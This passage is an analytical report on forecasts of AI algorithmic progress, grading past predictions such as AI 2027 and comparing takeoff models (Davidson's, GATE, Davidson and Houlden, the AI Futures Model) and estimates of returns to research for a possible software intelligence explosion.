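The multiplier contributed more to the forecast's error than the baseline did, and Epoch's raw vision figure was more accurate than the adjusted one. The multiplier's median in the specification is about 0.66, and its distribution implies roughly an 80% chance that transformative models would improve more slowly than vision models. Multiplying the baseline of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year by this median gives a central rate of about 1.8x a year. The specification also lists a higher baseline of 0.55, which matches an earlier staff poll and gives 2.3x. Over three years these rates compound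 to about 6-fold and 12-fold, compared with 20-fold for the language-model trend of 2.7x a year.

Even so, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median date of 2029. Like Cotra's, its forecast date depended on several other inputs, including growth in spending and the compute requirement.

### RAND's projections, April 2025

*Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), a RAND report, made conditional projections without a headline yearly rate. It identified two ways algorithms could improve greatly in the near term. Developers could produce better training data, by generating it artificially or pruning what they have, or they could find methods that need less computation than the Transformer or learn more from each training step. If neither succeeded, lack of data would stop models from scaling efficiently, and small, specialised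 systems would dominate. If only the data improved, work on large models would continue, but small ones would still dominate. If both succeeded, ever-larger models would remain important.

Forecasts of this kind are hard to grade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that no leading company did a substantially larger training run in 2025 than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February, though it was very unsure. That estimate fits the first two scenarios. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes part of the fast progress in 2025 to easy gains in reinforcement learning, a source of progress that doesn't fit neatly into either of RAND's channels.

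### AI 2027 and its grading

*AI 2027*, a scenario that members of the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made dated predictions about how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress. Its supporting document, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without AI systems from after 2024, while training compute stays roughly fixed.

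| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25x | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250x | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000x | – |

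The forecast's dates come from dividing the time humans would need to do the research by the speed-up from AI. For example, four years of human work takes about four months if the speed-up rises from 5x to 25x. The speed-up estimates came from surveys of AI researchers and the forecasters' own reasoning. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that AI would make coding about 100 times faster but the whole research process only 5 times faster, because researchers would still wait for experiments and discuss the results. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they accepted a somewhat less likely scenario to make it more detailed, and that its timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

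None of the four milestones was due by December 2026, but the scenario also contained earlier predictions. It predicted that AI's help would let the leading company make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the predictions and computing power was mostly on schedule, but the estimated speed-up of research was well behind. At that overall pace, the scenario's progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

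The uplift prediction scored 17% on this scale. One of the forecasters replied in the newsletter Second Thoughts that the low score is mostly because they have since lowered their estimate of the starting level. In April 2025 the group hadn't seen a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. As a made-up example, suppose the forecast was a rise from 1.2x to 1.5x, and the forecasters now believe uplift really rose from 1.05x to 1.25x. The true gain is two thirds of the predicted one, but measured from the old starting point of 1.2x it is only a sixth. The AI Futures Project therefore considers the grade arguably too harsh, though the original forecast still overestimated the level of uplift.

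### Forecasts of uplift in 2026

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous forecast, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups along the way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier after AI coding agents improved faster than the group had expected. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still.

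Greenblatt's forecasts also changed quickly. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he extrapolated the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and estimated that AI might start to speed up research substantially in about four years. He expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. By spring 2026, he expected that year's progress to be a decent amount faster than 2025's, and he had nearly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that new models had exceeded his expectations twice in a row, that he had seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years when the results were easy to check, and that he expected larger training runs.

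Greenblatt's estimates of uplift remained modest. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's staff said a new model had made them 4 times as productive, while Greenblatt put the true gain in labour productivity at around 1.6x. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Greenblatt's two estimates are compatible, because if labour and experiment compute counted equally in research input, 1.6 times as much labour would multiply the total by the square root of 1.6, or about 1.26.

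METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026 found much faster growth, estimating that the company's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9x their earlier rate. On the face of it, Greenblatt's range was too low and the AI 2027 prediction for the end of 2026 was accurate.

### Which way the errors ran

Forecasts of the long-run efficiency trend were too low. Extending Hernandez and Brown's trend underestimated progress, Cotra's rates were lower still, and the central rate in the Direct Approach was also below the later measurement. These three errors are not independent, because all the forecasts started from progress in image recognition, and Cotra and Epoch's researchers both judged that more general systems would improve more slowly than the narrow ones already measured.

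Although forecasts of efficiency since 2020 have been too low, short-range forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were too high. The AI 2027 team expected a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that forecasts had been too high, but argued that forecasters shouldn't change their views much as a result.

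### Changes in what people measured

Part of the apparent error in Cotra's forecast of 1.3x a year comes from a change of definition. The 2.7x figure covers only pretraining, whereas Epoch's February 2026 best guess of about 10x a year covers all training. Cotra's forecast is too low by a factor of about 2 each year compared with the first estimate and almost 8 compared with the second. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the two estimates accounts for nearly two thirds of the larger gap. Some of that difference may be real acceleration, since the 10x estimate also describes more recent models, and nobody has separated the two effects.

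The broader measure is the fairer test of Cotra's forecast, because she was forecasting all the compute needed to train a transformative model, including post-training. Her error is therefore larger than the usual comparison with 3x suggests. For the Direct Approach, 2.7x is the better comparison, because its compute requirement came from a formula that relates pretraining compute to errors in predicting text.

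The uplift forecasts also use different definitions. Greenblatt's 1.6x describes the productivity of researchers, and the AI 2027 multiplier compares a whole company's algorithmic progress with what it would achieve without recent AI. METR's 1.9x compares growth in benchmark scores with growth before October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI, and METR attributes most, but not all, of the increase to AI. The match with the AI 2027 prediction is therefore partly a coincidence. Public evidence gives less support for rapid acceleration. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no clear change of pace in open contests to train small models faster, even though AI systems had contributed to two of them.

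## How current takeoff models represent algorithmic progress

Takeoff models simulate how fast AI would improve once AI systems help with AI research. The current ones descend from Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023. They include Epoch AI's GATE and a simulation by Davidson and Houlden, both from 2025, and the AI Futures Model, which the *AI 2027* forecasters built to replace their earlier, less detailed model. All four use a version of the research equation and differ mainly in what counts as research input and how AI systems add to it.

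### Research as a set of tasks

Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, started from the same quantity as Cotra's report, the training compute AI would need to do every task. His median estimate was 10^36 FLOP. His model counts better algorithms as more effective compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency brings AI as much closer to that requirement as doubling the number of chips. Epoch AI coded the simulation, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the settings and rerun it.

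The model's main addition to Cotra's was a feedback loop between AI and research:

1. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, rising from 20% to 100% over a set range of effective compute.
2. AI labour joins human labour on those tasks, which raises research input.
3. Research input raises software efficiency through the research equation.
4. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

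To add up the work on different tasks, Davidson used a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, one such function governs software research, another hardware research and a third the production of goods and services. The general form is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, x_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *x* is the work on each task, α is the task's weight and ρ (rho) sets how well one task can stand in for another. When ρ is negative, tasks that nobody speeds up hold back the total. For example, with ρ at −0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour on a third of the tasks multiplies output by only 2.25.

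The forecast date of full automation depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Closing a ten-billion-fold gap in effective compute takes 18 years at the 3.6x annual growth that Davidson expected and just under 10 years at the 10.7x that Crox measured. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2040 with his own settings and in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The earlier dates fit Crox's result.

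### Research spending as the only input

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds the same idea into a model of the world economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, other capital and research to maximise the value of consumption over time. Better software immediately makes the whole stock of chips more productive, whereas better hardware improves only chips bought afterwards. As effective compute rises, AI automates more of the economy, which raises output and allows more spending on research.

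In the notation of the research equation, with efficiency *A* set to 1 at the start of 2025 and *I* for yearly spending on software research, the growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, I^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}\left(1 - \frac{\log A}{\log A_{\max}}\right)$$

The bracketed term represents the ceiling on efficiency. It starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as efficiency approaches the maximum. If the maximum is a 10,000-fold gain, a 100-fold gain covers half the distance on a logarithmic scale, and the bracketed term by itself then halves the growth rate.

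Epoch's model uses spending as the input to software progress, with no separate terms for researchers, AI labour or experiment compute. The AI Futures Project describes both this model and Davidson's as splitting AI research into tasks, but the published equation for software does not include tasks. Epoch chose spending for simplicity and suggests lowering λ to represent research that depends on scarce human labour.

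They built the default values from several sources:

- The starting growth rate is 0.7 log points a year, about 2x, in line with earlier measurements.
- The returns to research labour are 1.25, an estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues from computer vision, computer chess and other fields.
- The exponent λ on labour is 0.4, from the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. The developers multiply it by 0.35, because extra money buys less than proportionally more labour, and get 0.14.
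- The exponent β is 0.4/1.25, or 0.32.
- The constant δ is whatever makes $5 billion of yearly spending produce the starting growth rate.

The published parameter table gives different results. It lists a default λ of 0.0625, which is below the bottom of the listed range, 0.14, so the two values appear to be swapped. Only 0.14 reproduces the starting rate of 0.7. With 0.0625 and the published constant, efficiency would grow at about 0.12 log points a year. The table and the accompanying text also differ on initial spending ($5 billion or $10 billion) and on the ceiling (10,000-fold or 100,000-fold).

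With λ at 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate of efficiency by only 10%. The returns to money are 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, well below the 1.25 for labour. To hold progress at 2x a year, even without a ceiling, spending would have to grow almost fivefold a year, and $5 billion growing at that rate would exceed world output in a little over six years. If spending grew 2.5x a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use for AI investment, efficiency growth would settle at about 1.5x a year. *GATE*'s default values therefore imply a slowdown, though the trends behind them show none.

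Holding spending flat separates the effect of each parameter from the planner's choices. Efficiency then rises about 24-fold over ten years with the lower ceiling and 26-fold with the higher one. Even the lowest ceiling in the suggested range, a 50-fold maximum, allows a 13-fold rise. The exponent β matters much more. Without any ceiling, the ten-year gain is about 200-fold with β at 0.1, 39-fold at the default and 8-fold with β at 1, and the developers consider that whole range plausible.

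According to the AI Futures Project, the model predicts AGI in 2034 with median settings. Epoch's developers warn that a single measure of efficiency does not distinguish methods that reduce the compute needed for an existing skill from methods that make a new skill possible. Their model also leaves out data and competition between companies. Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly when a result looks odd, because the program that searches for the planner's best choices can go wrong. Neither Epoch nor Davidson claims that these models work well for the period after AI research is fully automated.

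### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

That period is the subject of the simulation by Davidson and Houlden. It begins when AI systems can do all AI research, and it holds computing power fixed. AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, and three numbers determine the result:

- The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves once the automated researchers start work. The range runs from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
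- Returns to research, *r*, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.
- The distance to limits is how much more efficient software can become. As efficiency nears the limit, returns fall and progress slows.

A rough calculation shows the effects of the initial speed-up and *r*, assuming researchers never duplicate each other's work. At the older rate of 3x a year, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, so an initial speed-up of 8 cuts the first doubling to a little under a month. If *r* is 1.2, each later doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before, and without a limit, efficiency would become infinite within nine months. If *r* is 3.6, that would take less than two and a half months. If *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so efficiency doubles only three times in the first year. All these times are inversely proportional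 to the initial speed-up. With *r* at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite in about 35 months with a speed-up of 2 and in about two months with a speed-up of 32.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values drawn from the ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means total progress at recent rates, from chips as well as software.

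The estimate of the distance to limits came from interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, which others were asked to review. Critics, including Lukas Finnveden, objected that the range was too narrow. One author agreed that the real uncertainty is much larger than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions. This uncertainty affects the 20% figure more than the 60% one, because a distant limit matters mostly in runs that already accelerate.

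Davidson and Houlden estimate *r* mainly from how much less compute AI needs for the same performance, then raise the estimate because better methods also make AI smarter at a given level of compute. They express both gains as an increase in the number of AI workers. The AI Futures Project objects that this unit is unnatural, and expects that if an intelligence explosion happened, better judgement about which experiments to run would drive it.

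### Coding, experiments and research taste

The AI Futures Model has a separate variable for research taste, which covers choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model divides AI progress into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, a system that could replace a leading project's whole coding staff. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all the human researchers unnecessary. The third runs from there to superintelligence.

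In all three stages, the model calculates research input from coding labour, experiment compute and taste. For each coding task it adds human and AI labour together, and the share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. A CES function with ρ at −2 then combines the tasks, so extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all coding tasks, total coding labour would be 1.4 times as large if the human coders stayed on their old tasks, and 2.8 times as large if they all moved to the remaining half.

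The next step combines coding labour *L* with experiment compute *C* to give experiment throughput *X*:

$$X = \left[\alpha\, C^{0.65\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, L^{0.5\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -0.155$$

The exponents 0.5 and 0.65 are penalties for doing more work in parallel, so doubling the number of coders gives 1.4 times the useful labour. With ρ slightly below zero, labour can replace much of the compute but never all of it. If both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, automating half of all coding increases coding labour 2.8-fold but raises throughput by only 29%. Unlimited coding labour raises throughput about 87-fold. The modellers are very unsure of that limit, and their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2x to about 200x.

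Research input *R* is throughput multiplied by taste. Efficiency then follows the research equation with λ set to 1, since the penalties above already account for duplicated work. The resulting effective compute determines how much coding work AI can do and how good its taste is.

The model gives the median researcher a research taste of 1 and the best researcher in a thousand a taste of 3.7, so an experiment chosen by the latter is worth 3.7 times as much as one chosen by the former. AI taste rises as a power of effective compute, so every doubling of effective compute multiplies it by the same factor. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. That average rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

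Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding add less and less because experiment compute becomes scarce, so taste determines whether progress accelerates. If taste rises by a factor of 2^*m* with each doubling of efficiency, *A*, then the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *A*^(*m*−β) when compute and coding labour stay fixed. The growth rate rises if *m* is greater than β. This case, called a taste-only singularity, occurs in 38% of the model's simulations. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before, whereas with *AI 2027*'s settings each would take about 30% less time. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take 3.7 years in the median case and 1.4 years with *AI 2027*'s settings. The full simulations are faster because compute grows.

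### What moves the dates

The model converts effective compute into dates using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that AI completes with a given probability. More efficient algorithms lengthen the time horizon in the same way as more training compute. In December 2025, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 with Lifland's settings. He moved his own median to mid-2032 because the model may contain errors and because it assumes that data improves at the same pace as algorithms.

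Kokotajlo assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last, and he tested how much his forecast depends on this. If each doubling takes the same amount instead, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to do in the recent period of heavy reinforcement learning, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 even if the compute per doubling stays constant. The group's updates in 2026 moved its dates earlier.

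A comparison with the *AI 2027* model shows what its representation of algorithmic progress contributes. With median settings the older model reached the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one reaches it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years to four changes:

- About two years come from a smaller effect of AI assistance before full coding automation.
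- About one year comes from including experiment compute, since the old model counted only labour.
- About one year comes from slower expected growth in the leading project's compute and staff.
- About one year comes from new estimates of other parameters, mostly those for the time horizon.

Part of the two-year change comes from correcting an error in how the older model treated diminishing returns. That model assumed that a permanent 2x boost to research would make efficiency grow twice as fast forever, but under the research equation the speedup fades over time. The older model also had a bug that inflated the effect of AI assistance in the years before the superhuman coder.

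The parameter that most affects the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is the rate at which AI taste improves with effective compute. Lifland's settings give a 26% chance that this stage takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

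### Objections to the AI Futures Model

Critics doubt that the taste formula holds far above human level. The formula implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable, and nobody knows whether experiments that good exist. The modellers reply that the model also includes limits that flatten the curve, and that the formula fits reasonably well within the human range. They cite a survey of 12 people, in which the gain in taste per standard deviation was about the same near the top of the field as across its upper half. This supports the formula up to the level of the best researchers, but the forecasts of superintelligence depend on it holding beyond that level.

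Another objection is that the model uses a simple average of the research taste of a company's staff, although the best few researchers set the direction for everyone else and so probably contribute more than their share. The modellers had planned to replace the simple average but ran out of time. They also agreed that the penalties for parallel work should ideally differ between humans and AI systems, which might coordinate better. A superhuman researcher might also find ways to run experiments that need less compute. The values for combining labour and compute don't reflect that, because they describe human researchers who receive ten times the compute or unlimited coding help. Accounting for better coordination and more efficient experiments would probably make the model's takeoff faster.

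### One doubling of research labour in two models

*GATE* has no variable for research staff, but its λ of 0.14 combines a labour exponent of 0.4 with the assumption that labour scales with spending to the power of 0.35. If a company doubles its research staff and nothing else changes, efficiency therefore grows 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as fast. The starting rate rises from 0.70 to 0.92 log points a year, or from about 2.0x to 2.5x. Doubling the staff takes 7.2 times the spending. If the company then holds spending flat for ten years, efficiency rises about 38-fold instead of 24-fold.

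In the AI Futures Model, the same doubling gives 1.4 times the useful coding labour after the parallel penalty. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights, throughput rises by 19%. Average taste doesn't change, because the new staff are as good as the old, so efficiency grows 1.19 times as fast. Starting from the same rate of 0.70, it would grow by 0.83 log points a year, or about 2.3x. The equal weighting is an assumption. Throughput would rise by 29% if compute had a weight of one quarter, and by 9% if it had a weight of three quarters.

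The two models diverge much more at the large amounts of research labour that AI could supply. Multiplying labour by about a thousand speeds up progress 16-fold in GATE with an exponent of 0.4, but only about 4.5-fold in the AI Futures Model with equal weights, where unchanged experiment compute limits the gain. The models also differ in how efficiency gains feed back into research. In the AI Futures Model they directly improve AI's coding and taste, whereas in GATE they help research only by making the economy richer.

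### Measured values and judgements

The table compares the four models.

| | Davidson, 2023 | *GATE* | Davidson and Houlden | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software level | Efficiency multiplier on training compute | Efficiency multiplier on all compute, 1 at the start of 2025 | Efficiency, which sets the amount of AI labour | Efficiency multiplier on training compute |
| Research inputs | Human and AI labour, experiment compute | Dollars of research spending | AI labour, with compute fixed | Coding labour, experiment compute, research taste |
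| Substitution between labour and compute | Limited, through a CES function | None, since money is the only input | No separate term, part of *r* | ρ of −0.155, close to easy replacement at the margin |
| Diminishing returns | Ideas get harder to find | β of 0.32 and λ of 0.14 on spending | *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 | β, plus exponents of 0.5 on labour and 0.65 on compute |
| Ceiling | Yes, with the human brain as a guide | 10,000-fold or 100,000-fold | Yes, from interviews | Yes, at assumed limits of intelligence |
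| AI help before full automation | Share of research tasks rises from 20% to 100% | Only through a richer economy | Outside the main simulation | Rising share of coding, then better taste |

Researchers have measured some of the inputs, including the current growth rate of efficiency, the returns to research labour in fields such as computer vision and chess, and the time horizons of existing models. Using even these in a takeoff model requires judgement. For example, the Stockfish exponent describes the returns to volunteers' work on a chess program, and nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

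The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its estimate of how fast AI research taste improves is partly based on data. No long record of AI research taste exists, so the modellers used the speed at which AI systems moved through the human range on other measures. The time horizon that an Automated Coder needs is closer to pure judgement, and Kokotajlo considers values from a month to 100 years. Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up is also a judgement, because no company has yet automated all of its AI research.

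## Whether research returns diminish too fast to sustain acceleration

Automated research on a fixed stock of chips would speed itself up if and only if returns to research, *r*, are above 1. Published values of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and the economists who studied the question in 2026 disagree about how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself.

### Two uncertain growth rates

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, and both rates are uncertain. Tadepalli lists the published values next to his own. The chess figure comes from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and two others come from a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter by Ho and Parker Whitfill.

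| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range | Efficiency gain when cumulative research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.8x |
| Tadepalli | Four efficiency measures over growth in laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.1x |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.3x |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.4x |
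| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.7x |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, before their downward adjustment | – | 1–4 | 2x to 16x |

The efficiency half of the ratio could be too low or too high. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that earlier estimates of *r* assume efficiency progress of about 3x a year. With the same input growth, his best guess of 10x would raise the language-model value from 1.89 to about 4. He also thinks the estimates may be drastically too high, because they count gains from larger training runs as results of research effort. He leans against an explosive acceleration but gives roughly a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which software improves 100,000-fold in a year.

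Research input is also hard to measure. OpenAI's total staff has grown about 2.3x a year since late 2022, but not all of them do research. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. Labs also multiplied the compute they use for experiments. If efficiency grows at Tadepalli's 0.92 log points a year, dividing that rate by the growth in lab staff gives an *r* of 1.07. Adding experiment compute to the input lowers *r* to 0.80, and using sector-wide staff instead raises it to about 4.4.

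*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) recommends weighting each research input by its share of research spending. Companies don't publish those shares, and there is no public figure for what they spend on running AI systems as researchers. That spending may be growing very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

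The ratio also equals *r* only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. If research input has recently started to grow faster, efficiency growth hasn't caught up yet and the ratio understates *r*. The measurement periods also differ, since Tadepalli's staff figures start in late 2022 and his main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has a much better record of both terms. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, as fast as they can, until it reaches a fixed error in predicting web text. Since the chips and the target stay the same, the training time measures efficiency directly. It has fallen from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under 3 minutes. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* covers 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, each with its code changes.

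Later improvements have been smaller and taken more code. In a July study, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR values all the human effort so far at about $250,000.

These figures imply that *r* is about 1, since another $2,500 adds 1% to the total effort and buys a 1% improvement. If *r* has been 1 throughout, a 1% improvement cost only $250 when total effort was $25,000. Costs therefore rise even when *r* is constant, so rising costs alone don't show that *r* is falling. A falling *r* would appear as a downward bend in a log-log plot of efficiency against cumulative effort. If only the efficiency axis is logarithmic, the curve flattens even when *r* is constant.

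This estimate includes labour but not the computing power used for experiments. The contest also misses methods that improve results only in larger runs. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes such methods as an important source of gains.

AI agents have contributed a little. METR (2026) reported in April that four recent records were credited to them. In the July study, METR measured the budget above which human labour is better value than an AI agent. For individual models it was in the low thousands of dollars, which would buy an improvement of about 1% from human labour. METR did not test Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do better.

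### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

Tadepalli objects to how the standard research equation adds up researchers. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

He therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), at 0.61, the value in Epoch's *GATE* model. If σ were 0, extra work on one task could not make up for any missing work on another.

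If efficiency improves but capability does not, the human-only tasks hold research back. With a human staff of *L* and an automated share of α, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

With σ at 0.61, the limit is about 6 times what the staff could do alone if half of all tasks are automated, and about 370 times if 90% are.

If capability improves but efficiency does not, a fixed amount of AI labour spreads over more tasks. If a company's chips can do three times the work of its human staff, its total research capacity can never exceed four times that of the staff alone, even if AI learns to do every task.

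A software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff, needs returns above 1 on both measures, because the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

### From task lengths to an automated share

Efficiency returns are the usual *r*, but nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far each was automated, but it published only totals. Tadepalli estimates the automated share from METR's time horizon instead:

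1. He ranks tasks by how long a skilled human needs to complete them.
2. He assumes that an AI system can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it.
3. He weights tasks by their length, so the automated share is the share of working hours spent on tasks within the horizon.
4. He assumes that the share of hours in tasks longer than *T* falls in proportion to *T*^(−*k*).

METR has timed skilled people on 96 of its tasks, and these give a *k* of 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023, which means it has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. With research staff growing by 0.86 log points a year, capability returns are

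$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1 - 0.61) \times 0.86}$$

which comes to 3.45 with unrounded inputs. His 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

The value of *k* is uncertain. Tadepalli fitted it to only the 15 of 96 tasks that are longer than four hours. Including every task above one hour gives 0.52 instead, which lowers capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, unlike much research. Even so, no single input at the unfavourable end of its range pushes capability returns below 1, though some combinations do, such as a *k* of 0.52 with no substitution between tasks.

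Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli averages four growth rates, in log points a year:

- 1.17 for the computing needed to run a model at a fixed score, with half of the total weight.
- 0.99 for the pretraining compute of language models, with a sixth.
- 0.92 for image recognition, with a sixth.
- 0.09 for the part of pretraining progress that does not depend on the size of the run, with a sixth.

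The average is 0.92. Without the 0.09 figure, efficiency returns would be about 1.26 instead of 1.07.

### What the 49% figure measures

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from the ranges he considered plausible. Capability returns and efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only capability returns did so in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

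Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so the rate of efficiency progress strongly affects the outcome. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. This rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 11% for the growth of research input and 24% for the other five inputs together.

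The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would change it. Leaving out the 0.09 figure, for example, would raise the share of draws in which efficiency returns exceed 1 from 56% to roughly 70%. His range for efficiency growth, 1.5x to 7.5x a year, excludes both the 0.09 figure and Ho's best guess of 10x, although Ho's guess concerns training and Tadepalli needs the efficiency of running models.

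The model omits factors that could matter as much as its inputs, including experiment compute, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI systems that choose research directions better than any human, which could make one more likely. All of its data come from years when staff and computing power were growing, while the question concerns a period when both are fixed. The result mainly shows that efficiency returns are too close to 1 to tell whether they are above or below it. In the model, lowering them by about 6% from the central estimate would rule out an explosion.

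### How much research a better model must add

Cunningham and colleagues approach the same question from the other direction. They calculate how much each improvement in AI must add to research for the loop to sustain itself. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The returns to research, *r*. They assume that efficiency and research input both grow 3x a year, which makes *r* equal to 1.
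- The rise in AI capability from better algorithms. Each log point of efficiency (a factor of 2.7) adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The rise in research effort, in log points, from each additional point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence on this.

If the first two numbers are 1 and 6.5, the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

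Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening.

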